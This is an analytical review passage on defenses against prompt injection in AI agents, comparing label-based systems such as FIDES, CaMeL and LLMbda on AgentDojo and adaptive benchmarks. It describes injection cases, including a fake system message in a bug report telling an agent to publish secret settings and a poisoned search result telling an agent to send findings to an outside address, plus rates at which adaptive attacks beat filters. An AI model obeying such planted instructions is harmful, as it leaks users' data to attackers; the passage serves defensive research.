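Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces it with the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker files what looks like an ordinary report about a failed build, but a fake system message at the bottom tells the agent to open a file of secret settings and post its contents as a public comment.

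By default, the controller hides all untrusted tool outputs, so the main model sees only a variable, and a quarantined model without tools does any summarizing. If the developer turns hiding off and relies on the policies, the main model reads the fake message and may well follow it by opening the secret file. Because that file is private, reading it makes the whole context private, and the controller then blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it. Microsoft recommends hiding as the stronger protection, but it requires a second model call and leaves the agent working from summaries.

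Stopping an attack and restricting a context are separate goals, as the two settings show. Both prevent publication of the secret file, but with hiding turned off, the model has already read the attacker's message and the secret file by the time the controller intervenes.

Microsoft also lists the release's weaknesses, including that one untrusted item restricts the rest of a run. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public. That default makes the feature easy to add to an existing agent, but a missing label switches the protection off without warning. A domain gate with the same default would admit everything from a new, unlabeled tool until someone noticed.

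### Screening the context and asking the user

Security researchers call the steady spread of restrictive labels "label creep". *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by hiding parts of the conversation anew at each step, because a model's next move usually depends on only a little of what it has read. For example, an agent that opened an untrusted recipe an hour ago doesn't need the recipe to check the user's calendar.

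RTBAS divides the conversation into labeled regions. Before the model writes anything, a program called a screener picks out the regions that seem relevant to the next step, and the controller joins their labels. The controller then redacts every region whose label isn't at or below that join, and the model sees only the rest. If the model requests a tool call and the join is too restrictive for that tool, the controller asks the user whether to go ahead.

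Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the conversation and names the relevant regions. The other estimates each region's relevance from attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on each piece of its input. The scores come from a small open model, and a simple neural network turns them into a yes or no for each region. The network was right about 81 percent of the time on test data. Both screeners need much less computation than an earlier method that reran the model on different subsets of its input to see which mattered. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the earlier method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical set of labels, and theirs needs one.

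The screener errs about one time in five, which would be alarming in a filter that had to catch attacks. Here its mistakes can make the agent less useful but can't break the security guarantee, because simple redaction software enforces whatever label the screener chooses. If the screener overlooks an untrusted page that the model needs, the page is redacted and the model does a worse job. If it includes a page that the model doesn't need, the label is stricter than necessary and the user gets a pointless question.

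When a task needs untrusted data, the user still has to decide whether to accept it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an agent to find a recipe for lamingtons, a kind of sponge cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a website that anyone could have written. Labels can't show whether desiccated coconut belongs on the list, so the controller has to ask the user.

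Redaction is based on labels, not relevance. If the screener selects one untrusted page, the join becomes untrusted, and every other untrusted page with the same secrecy level becomes visible too. This doesn't matter for prompt injection, since the context is already untrusted and the controller will treat it that way, but it would for a domain-only rule. If the catalogue's purity figures and supplier names shared one label, a step that needed a purity figure would also expose the names.

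### What explicit secrecy leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose an agent makes a series of tool calls, starting from stored data *d*₁. Let *g* be the combined effect of those calls on the stored data. Now take any other starting data *d*₂ that has the same public parts and possibly different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

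if *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public parts, so do *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂).

Repeating the same calls with different secrets must not change anything public. This rules out copying a secret into a public place, directly or through a calculation.

The definition keeps the series of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which calls the agent chose. An agent might read a confidential medical result, then open a public page about diet if the result is good or about surgery if it is bad. The content of each request doesn't depend on the result, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who can see which page it opened can tell whether the result was good or bad. The definition also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

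This would be a leak under noninterference, the stronger property, which requires that changing the secrets changes nothing the observer can see. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for their agents because it would essentially ban any call with a public effect after any call that might have read a secret. Explicit secrecy is an established compromise that systems for tracking private data on phones and in web browsers have used for years.

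A controller can track more of these flows if it has the whole plan in front of it. *SPA* (2026) describes a verifier that goes through a written plan in order and keeps a program-counter label, which records the data that decided whether the current step runs at all. The label of a step that uses the variables *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

pc ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ),

where pc is the program-counter label and λ(*x*) is the label of *x*. When the plan enters a loop over some data, the verifier joins the label of that data to pc for every step inside. In the medical example, both requests would sit inside a branch that depends on the result, so both would carry its secret label and the verifier would refuse them.

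### Programming the isolation

Garby and colleagues obtain a form of noninterference for agents that write and run their own code. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which programs can manipulate the conversation with the model. One operation sends the model a prompt and returns its answer. Another, `fork`, runs part of the program in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. A third, `clear`, empties the current conversation.

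A quarantined model then takes a single line, which in simplified notation looks like this:

```
category = fork (clear; ask("Sort this email into one of three groups: " + email))
```

The fork keeps the email out of the main conversation, which continues without any record of the exchange. Clearing the copy first prevents the model that reads the email from seeing the earlier conversation. The answer is kept and still carries the email's untrusted label. FIDES and CaMeL build this separation into their architecture, whereas in LLMbda a developer decides where to use it. A program could also fork without clearing, for example to give the model detailed instructions once and then have it process three addresses separately.

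Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation. If the model's reply is code, the interpreter runs it under the conversation's label. Even if an attacker controls every word of that code, nothing it computes can have a less restrictive label than the conversation's.

One example shows how strict the rules are. A program starts a public conversation by telling the model that *x* is false. It then checks a secret, and if the secret is true, it tells the model to set *x* to true. The interpreter halts the program at this point. Marking the conversation as secret from here on would not prevent a leak, because if the secret had been false, the program would have sent nothing and the conversation would have stayed public. A public answer of "false" would then reveal the secret. CaMeL has no such check for its variables, one of the gaps that Garby and colleagues found in it.

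The main theorem has to deal with two complications. Language models are random, so the same program can give different results, and some runs never finish. The theorem therefore compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see, and let *μ* and *ν* give the probability of each result that the observer could get from them. If every run finishes, then *μ* = *ν*, and the observer learns nothing. If some don't, the theorem limits the difference:

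Δ(*μ*, *ν*) ≤ ½ (div(*μ*) + div(*ν*)).

Here div is the probability that a run doesn't finish, and Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each result. If 4 percent of runs fail to finish from one starting point and 6 percent from the other, Δ is at most five percentage points. Runs that a security check halts count as unfinished, so an observer may learn something when the controller blocks a call.

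A second theorem covers endorsement, in which a program relabels untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement gives up some protection against manipulation, but it can't weaken the protection of secrets. Garby and colleagues proved both theorems in the proof assistant Lean. Their interpreter is also written in Lean, and the proofs are about this interpreter, the same program that calls the language model. The guarantees therefore apply to every agent written in LLMbda, whereas Costa and colleagues' proof covers one particular agent loop. Both theorems depend on the developer labeling the data sources correctly and putting checks on the sensitive tools. LLMbda also models tools and data as part of the program, so its connection to real outside services is less developed.

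This strictness affects how developers have to build agents that write code, because these agents usually need several attempts and learn from the error messages. If an attempt has read untrusted data, its error message is untrusted, and so is every later program the model writes in response. CaMeL runs its retry loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. It censors the error messages, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough. Garby and colleagues first have the agent practice in an artificial world, where every tool response is trustworthy because the developers made it up. The agent runs its program on the real data only once the program works. A materials assistant could likewise practice on an invented catalogue, so the model that writes the plan would never see an error message about a real supplier.

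### Finding influence after a run

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, groups CaMeL and FIDES with a system called NeuroTaint as defenses that track information flow. Unlike the other two, NeuroTaint examines the log of a finished run. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it to determine whether a particular piece of untrusted text influenced a particular action. Labels like those in FIDES can't show this, because they mark everything the model writes after reading the text, whether or not the text influenced it.

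NeuroTaint first looks for traces of the text itself. It can add a unique marker to a tool output and search for that marker in later calls. It also looks for copied fragments and compares meanings, which can reveal a passage that the model has reworded. In one test scenario, a web page contains instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, rewritten in an analyst's style. The report then includes the patient's diagnosis and treatment but none of the note's original sentences.

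If NeuroTaint finds no trace, it tests for influence on the agent's decisions. In another scenario, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent complies by calling a different tool from the one it would normally use. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the search result influenced the decision. The answer is a prediction, and its confidence score is the judging model's own estimate, so the result is much weaker evidence than a proof.

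The third kind of influence passes through memory. An agent might store a financial forecast in one session and use it for a report in a later session that has no record of where the forecast came from. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves the text.

Cai and colleagues report that NeuroTaint identifies these flows far more accurately than FIDES does. That result is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defense. FIDES would treat the context as untrusted as soon as the poisoned search result entered it, and a policy that requires a trusted context would block the call whatever had caused it. FIDES uses broad labels because a controller that must decide before a call runs is safer if it assumes that any untrusted data in the context could have influenced the call.

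NeuroTaint can't keep text from reaching the model, since it runs after the model has read everything. But a developer could use it to check whether a supplier's name that slipped into the context affected the assistant's later choices. Its mistakes suggest that this would be difficult. Most of its false alarms occurred when the output was on the same topic as the untrusted text, or when the model could have already known the information from its training.

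## How well do these designs stop prompt injection, and what do they cost?

Most of the evidence comes from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, which simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a travel service, a bank account and Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. They paired every user task with every injection task from the same setting, so the 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks in banking make 144 pairs. After each run, the benchmark checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

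AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it. For example, if an attack uses the body of one email, the bodies of all emails are untrusted. This is reasonable for a clean comparison, but it makes the test easier than real life, because a company that deploys an agent has no list of the fields attackers will use.

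### What FIDES stopped

In the first version of their paper, Costa and colleagues ran each planner with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads everything and with one that handles untrusted data only as variables it can never look inside. They also tested Tool Filter, a probabilistic defense in which the model discards the tools it doesn't expect to need before it starts. The table gives the number of successful injections after they corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand.

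| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 20 | not tested |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without the checks, FIDES did about as well as Tool Filter. Nothing prevented its planner from opening an untrusted variable and following instructions in it, so hiding text helps only as long as the planner leaves it hidden. The planner that can't open variables needed no checks.

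Before the hand corrections, the scores with checks weren't all zero. AgentDojo had counted some attacks as successful although the controller had blocked the call. Others led to actions that the policies allow, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and disclosed nothing private. In a third group, the injected text changed what the agent wrote but not which tools it called. Costa and colleagues don't count these as successes, which is consistent with their policies, but a user who receives a distorted summary might disagree. The corrected scores of zero therefore mean that no attack violated the policies.

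The count of 152 is now mainly of historical interest because newer models resist the benchmark's standard attack much better. *AutoDojo* reports that the attack succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense installed. The zeros depend less on the model, because the controller blocks a forbidden call no matter which model requests it.

### What the checks cost

A policy can also block something the user wanted. Costa and colleagues measured this in runs without attacks, and the table shows the percentage of user tasks each planner completed.

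| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks greatly reduce the number of tasks the basic planner completes, because once it reads an untrusted email or web page, they block much of what it could do next. Travel is an exception because many of its tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data reaches the wrong person, which doesn't happen in these tasks. FIDES loses less because it keeps its context trusted for longer. Averaged over the four workplaces, FIDES completes 50 percent of the tasks with checks and the basic planner completes 42 percent, while an agent with no protection completes 84 percent.

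Part of that gap was due to GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names and often failed to send questions to the quarantined model when it could have. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the planner requested the full list of channels anyway and unnecessarily made its own context untrusted. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model also from 2024, handled the variables much better. With checks on, switching to o1 raised FIDES's lead over the basic planner from 8 to 16 percentage points and FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41 to 68 percent. With checks off, FIDES trailed the basic planner by about 24 points using GPT-4o and by 6.3 using o1.

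Current models would probably narrow the gap further, but they can't complete the tasks that the policies forbid, such as the banking tasks that depend on instructions in an untrusted file.

Completion scores can also be too high. In one task, the user asks the agent to change their password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions, but the planner, without reading them, treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted the task as complete, and the agent had violated no policy. The planner that never opens variables also completed some tasks without the information needed to do them properly, partly by guessing.

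### LLMbda and CaMeL on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues ran their LLMbda agent on the 144 banking pairs three times with each of three models, including GPT-5.2, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent resisted the attack in all but two runs, which were the forged payment requests described earlier. They also reran CaMeL with two of the models. The table gives the percentage of banking tasks that the agents completed without an attack.

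| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks always on | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| CaMeL, no checks | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, with checks | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The LLMbda agent completes about as many tasks as CaMeL does with CaMeL's checks turned off. Turning those checks on roughly halves CaMeL's completion rate. The comparison between the two agents is imprecise, because there are only 16 tasks and the 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way. The halving is better supported. Garby and colleagues cite a separate test of TypeGuard, a similar system written in the programming language Haskell, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. TypeGuard completed 15 without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies.

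The comparison doesn't show that LLMbda enforces the same rules with a smaller loss in task completion, because its agent implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies and can endorse a file in advance, which lets it act on text that CaMeL would treat as untrusted. Without endorsement, its completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6 to 54.2 percent. Some of the difference between the two systems therefore comes from trusting more text, which also let both successful attacks through.

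The security figures also give little evidence of how much CaMeL's checks help. With the checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that Garby and colleagues could score, and with the checks on, none succeeded. CaMeL's two-model design and the models' own resistance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so this benchmark leaves very few on which to test the checks.

CaMeL lost less performance in other tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results from CaMeL's developers, who reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. That seven-point loss is much smaller than a halving. Banking is probably a hard case because so many of its tasks depend on instructions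 in a file, so predicting the loss for another agent would require knowing how common such tasks are in its work.

### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed strings that existed before most of these defenses did, so they can't show how well a defense works against an attacker who keeps rewording the attack. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have already made the mistake of relying on such tests, with defenses that train the model or filter its input. Most of twelve published defenses of that kind had reported almost no successful attacks, but when another team adapted its attacks to them, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. Repeated attempts alone can be enough to get past a model's defenses. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with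 ten and 63 percent with a hundred.

*AutoDojo* automates this kind of test. A language model repeatedly revises an injection, and its only feedback is whether each version succeeded. The paper covers ten defenses and five main target models. The table gives the attack's success rates against four of those defenses on an agent that runs GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
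|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters tool outputs | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool outputs | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | Filters tool outputs | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with a language model as one of the judges | 2.6 | 6.4 |

PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack every time, but it failed more than a quarter of the time against the adaptive one. DRIFT failed less often against the adaptive attack, and its weak point seems to be the part that depends on a model's judgment. CaMeL, whose checks don't depend on an injection's wording, was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. The PIGuard and ProtectAI filters reduced completion by a quarter to a half on every model because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed.

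How precisely the user specifies the task also affects how often attacks succeed. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" fully specifies the action, whereas with "do all the tasks on my to-do list" the actions depend on outside text. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the action open, and between 43 and 64 percent of the time when the request was more specific. Assistants are most useful for open requests, but FIDES and CaMeL have the most trouble completing them because the requests are data-dependent, as Costa and colleagues define the term.

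FIDES isn't among *AutoDojo*'s ten defenses. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive evaluation of what they call out-of-band defenses, which enforce rules outside the model. Their paper discusses FIDES and CaMeL at length, but they tested only Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions that a language model writes and updates. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces and repeated the whole experiment three times.

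Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An adaptive attack on the model that updates the permissions succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. But under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of completed tasks from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

This is weak evidence for the whole class of designs, as Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, acknowledge. They wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and the changes meant to deceive Progent may have made the small model less likely to obey the injection. *AutoDojo*'s automated attacker did somewhat better against Progent, with a 7.7 percent success rate on GPT-4o-mini. Both results fit the view that a deterministic check is harder to beat than a filter, because the attacker has to find a harmful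 action that the rules permit. An attack built only from permitted actions would test this better, but Narisetty and colleagues leave it for later work.

### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues think that comparisons of completion rates have been unfair to information-flow control. When FIDES blocks a call, the benchmark usually records a failed task. An undefended agent runs the same call and gets full credit, but a careful company would require a person to approve every consequential action, as GitHub Copilot does by default for tools that do more than read. The usual comparison therefore assumes no human help for FIDES and, implicitly, unlimited help for the undefended agent.

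They propose two measures instead. Let *n* be the number of tasks, and let *v*ᵢ be the number of tool calls in the agent's run on task *i* that the policy doesn't allow without approval. The human-approval load is the sum of *v*ᵢ over the tasks that the agent completes. The completion rate with at most *k* approvals is

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any human approval, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with no limit on approvals. Only successful runs count toward the load, on the assumption that a person would approve the calls in a run that is going well and stop one that is not making progress.

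Kolluri and colleagues also designed Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES by showing the planner the label of its own context and the policy for each tool. The planner has to justify opening a variable before it does so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data rather than a single action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. An agent that opens the email without endorsement needs ten approvals, whereas Prudentia can ask once whether the email is trustworthy and then do all ten. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

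| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| Basic with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1 |

The first three agents had about the same ordinary completion rates, so here the labels reduced approvals without reducing the number of tasks completed. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7 against 73.2 percent). On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use imitations of GitLab and Reddit, injections diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The WASP tasks only involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the planner never has to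 read untrusted text to choose its next step.

Approval load seems to measure the drawbacks of these designs better than completion alone, because it counts the interruptions that lead users to click "OK" without reading. But no people took part in these tests. The measure counts how often the agent would ask, and assumes that the user always answers correctly. This assumption makes endorsement in particular look better than it should, because wrongly endorsing a to-do list authorizes everything on it, whereas wrongly approving a payment loses only that payment. The checks also replace only the approvals that guard against attacks. A model can misunderstand an honest request even when everything in its context is trusted, and labels can't be used to detect that mistake.

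### What the scores say about reading

Nearly all the security scores above measure whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and none measures what the model read. In the tests of FIDES, no injection succeeded against either the basic planner with checks or the planner that handles only variables. But the basic planner read the injected text in full and requested calls that the controller then blocked, while the other planner read none of it. Both planners did equally well at stopping prompt injection, but the basic planner's result would count as a failure under a domain-only rule.

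Narisetty and colleagues found that no attack succeeded in the workspace tasks even without a defense, so they examined what had happened. In one run, the user asked about appointments on a certain day, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward a security code. The small model read the entry, ignored the instruction and listed the appointments. The benchmark correctly scored this as safe, although nothing had kept the injected text out of the model's context.

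The benchmarks also have no category for harmless text that a model shouldn't see. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted only if an attacker could use it, so the model could still see everything else. An assistant that read the materials laboratory's entire supplier catalogue and then ordered the right powder would get a perfect score for both security and task completion.

The task-completion figures apply slightly better to a domain gate. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, the planner that could never open a variable completed between 38 and 57 percent of the tasks in each workplace, which roughly indicates how well an agent can work around hidden fields. But a domain gate would hide different fields, and its effect on task completion would depend on how often a decision about materials requires a price or a delivery date. To test such a gate, an evaluator would have to search the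 assistant's context at every step for information from outside the domain and count any it found as a failure, even if the assistant never used it.

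## What changes when the rule concerns relevance instead of trust?

An evaluator can search a context for outside information only if someone has defined which information counts as outside. Suppose that everything the tools could report divides into *d*, the facts that belong to the domain, and *o*, all the others. For the materials assistant, the melting point of zirconia is part of *d*, and the name of the company that sells it is part of *o*. Let C(*d*, *o*) be the text in the assistant's context when those are the facts. The domain-only rule then requires that

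C(*d*, *o*) = C(*d*, *o*′) for all *d*, *o* and *o*′.

Changing facts outside the domain must not change a single character of the context. If two versions of the catalogue agree about the chemistry but list the zirconia powder at $140 and $95 a kilogram, the assistant must read the same text in either case.

The domain-only rule applies noninterference, which researchers at SRI developed, to facts from outside the domain instead of secrets. When the aim is secrecy, the observer is usually an outsider, and the model might leak data to them. Under the domain-only rule, the model is the observer, and most of the data to keep from it are public.

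The rule covers a whole run, but a developer can check it one tool output at a time. It holds if, for any given context and request from the model, the text the gate adds next depends only on *d*. Two runs with the same *d*, the same instructions and the same random choices by the model, but different outside facts *o* and *o*′, start with equal contexts, so the model makes the same first request in both. The gate then adds the same text, which leaves the contexts equal at the second step, and so on to the end. Error messages and empty results count as added text. The argument also assumes that the user's request doesn't depend on *o*, so a researcher who types that a certain supplier has run out of zirconia breaks the rule before any tool runs.

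Costa and colleagues found noninterference too strict because it blocks public actions once an agent has read a secret. That objection has less force here because the assistant chooses its calls from a context that contains no outside facts, so its choices can't reveal any and the calls can go ahead. An objection from Dongol applies more strongly. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free has to disclose the user's data, which noninterference forbids, so somebody must write a release policy for each task. The materials assistant has the same problem when the researchers want a coating made from powders they can buy, because availability is an outside fact.

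### HIDE with two subject labels

FIDES could enforce much of this rule with the machinery it already has. As in the earlier example with subject labels, HIDE would put variables in place of the excluded fields, and two labels in the order

in domain ⊑ outside

are enough. If every field has the correct one and the context's label stays at "in domain", no text that the agent copies or computes from *o* can reach the context, which takes care of the explicit flows. Implicit flows remain, since HIDE would still show how many suppliers a list contains.

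Keeping the context's label fixed also rules out the releases that make FIDES flexible, even the yes-or-no answers that are safe enough against prompt injection. For example, the answer to "Is this powder in stock?" is a complete fact about logistics, and it makes C(*d*, *o*) differ from C(*d*, *o*′).

All of this depends on the labels being correct, and for relevance nobody has a dependable way to produce them.

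### Source labels and content labels

Trust depends on where data come from, so a developer can label a tool's output before the tool returns anything. A web page of accurate chemistry is still untrusted, because a stranger could have written something else there.

Relevance depends on the content. The literature search may return two passages from the same paper, one about the crystal structure of zirconia and one thanking the company that paid for the work, so a label for the source can't separate them. *Secure Databases* (1979) found this limit in the early mechanisms for tracking information flow. They recorded which source a piece of data came from, but they didn't interpret the data or track what a user had already learned, and a domain gate needs to do both. The paper concluded that these mechanisms were the wrong tool for protecting databases against users who piece answers together.

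Source labels work when a source is narrow enough. The simulator returns only predicted properties of materials, so one label can cover everything it produces. A single label is nearly as safe for the catalogue's purity column, but not for its remarks column, where a supplier might write "Tested at our Lyon plant, ships within six weeks" next to a note about grain size.

Military database designers had to label content decades ago, with advantages that a domain gate lacks, including official guides to what was secret and staff trained to apply them. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, uses the example of a fictional technology company with a table of research projects. One rule makes a project's whole record sensitive if its description contains sensitive information. The database can't apply that rule, so the survey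 leaves it to whoever types in the record. Ashby also reported, at a workshop whose papers Burns (1993) collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, that many of the official guides weren't detailed enough for a designer to work out the label of an individual field.

Relevance also varies with the task. A six-week delivery time doesn't affect which ceramic survives 1,200 °C, but it matters a lot if the researchers need a sample by Friday. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) discuss the "semantic boundary problem" of determining what data a task requires when someone has described it in ordinary language. They suggest approaching it through contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same information can be appropriate to share in one setting and inappropriate in another, depending on the sender, the recipient,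 the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A fixed tag on a catalogue field records at most one of these factors, the type of information.

The phrase "relevant to the domain" can therefore mean either "about materials" or "helpful for a decision about materials". Prices, delivery times and even strikes at a port can be relevant in the second sense. The first sense fits the reason for the rule better, since the developers wanted an assistant that learns nothing about companies and logistics. It also lets them write the labels once instead of for every request, but the assistant then can't do some of the work the researchers would like from it.

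Military practice has both kinds of rule. A compartment is a subject area that a person needs formal clearance to read about, and computers enforce compartments with labels. The informal "need to know" rule adds that someone with the right clearance must still need a document for their work. Ashby and colleagues explain that, with paper documents, the person holding the document decides whether they need it. They add that research on inference had dealt only with classified information and not with informal need to know. A developer who defines relevance by subject matter can borrow from decades of work on compartments, but there was much less to borrow for a definition based on usefulness, which resembles informal need to know.

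### When permitted facts add up to an excluded one

Even correct labels on every separate fact may not be enough. In an example from Schlorer, an engineering department has one female professor and publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men. Subtracting the second from the first gives her salary, which neither total reveals alone.

Researchers on multilevel databases, which hold data at several secrecy levels, call a broader version of this the aggregation problem. It arises when a collection of items needs a higher label than any single item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Another is a list of army units. Information about each unit is unclassified, but someone who read the whole list could estimate the army's fighting capacity.

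This conflicts with a consequence of the join rule that Sandhu calls reasonable, namely that data that may flow into a place separately may also flow there together. The conflict is sharpest when both facts have the same label, because

in domain ⊔ in domain = in domain.

No choice of labels for the result can change this, because joining a label with itself gives the same label. Denning also assumed that the join doesn't depend on how a program combines the data. The difference between two salary totals therefore gets the same label as the two totals printed side by side.

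Suppose the catalogue lists a zirconia powder with a purity of 99.97 percent, a grain size of 40 nanometers and a trace of a certain additive, and only one company sells it. Each of these properties is a fact about a material, but together they identify the company. A gate that admits all three satisfies the formal rule, because what it admits depends only on *d*. The equation compares worlds with the same *d* and different *o*, but if *d* already determines the supplier, no two such worlds have different suppliers. The rule therefore limits what enters the context but not what a reader can infer from it.

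A stricter rule would require the domain to be inferentially closed, a condition that Ashby and colleagues take from the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer. Applied to combinations of facts, it requires that

if someone can infer *y* from facts in D, then *y* is in D,

where D is the set of permitted facts. The facts of materials science aren't closed in this sense, as the example of the powder shows. A developer could close the set by adding everything that follows from it, but that would let the supplier in. Otherwise the developer has to remove facts until nothing outside follows from the rest.

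Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, defends the second course. Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, and relied on what officials there called the keystone principle, under which nobody may divide a secret into pieces that are all unclassified. If the titles of a department's research projects together reveal a secret trend, some of the titles must be secret. The join rule then works again, because at least one piece carries the higher label and the whole inherits it. For the catalogue, this would mean withholding the grain size or the additive, so the assistant would lose a chemical fact that it may need.

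Experts disagreed about this, as Quist acknowledged, and US rules still allow the approach he opposed. *Compilation* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, permits officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that meets the standard for secrecy. Quist's main objection was that an adversary can collect the unclassified pieces anyway. This objection is weaker against a domain gate, because the restricted model can't collect pieces itself. The gate supplies everything the model reads during the run, so it could record what it has admitted and withhold the third fact after admitting the first two.

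A rule with this kind of memory has a precedent in the Chinese Wall policy for financial analysts. An analyst can start with any company, but after seeing its confidential plans may not advise its competitors. For aggregation, it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Ashby and colleagues describe an employer whose secret research areas someone could guess from the degrees of its staff, and they ask how many employees' degrees make up a dangerous collection. It could be ten people's, ten percent of the staff's, or those of everyone on one project. Ashby found guides for some army systems that classified any set of more than five records as secret, but five has no obvious connection to what a reader could infer.

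Designers can deal with combinations of data they have thought of. In one of the papers that Burns collected, Garvey, Lunt and Stickel describe a database that keeps names in one table and salaries in another, with a secret table linking them. Someone then adds each employee's start date to the salary table. Colleagues often know when a person started, so the date reveals whose salary it is. Moving the start date to the table of names solves the problem, but the designer must first notice that start dates identify people.

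Stronger enforcement doesn't help with any of this, because nobody has bypassed the controls. Ashby and colleagues point out that a database with the highest official security rating is no better protected against inference than one with a lower rating. They also report that a general solution is impossible, because no designer can account for everything a reader knows and might work out from it. A gate can track what it has admitted, but not what the model learned in training.

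### Ordinary data and the timing of the check

Prompt injection requires an attacker, and most untrusted web pages do no harm because they contain no hostile instructions. An honest catalogue entry still breaks a domain-only rule if it reaches the context whole. Kochar and colleagues discuss a related privacy problem that can also arise when everyone involved is honest. In "model context contamination", an agent's reasoning takes in more information than is necessary or appropriate.

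A gate will therefore meet excluded information all the time, and small error rates add up. Suppose the assistant looks at 50 catalogue entries in a run, each with three outside fields, and the gate correctly withholds each field 99 percent of the time. The expected number of leaks is 150 × 0.01 = 1.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

One advantage of having no attacker is that the gate's error rate on catalogue entries should stay about the same from month to month, because nobody is rewording the entries to get them past it. This advantage disappears if suppliers learn that an AI reads their entries and start writing for it.

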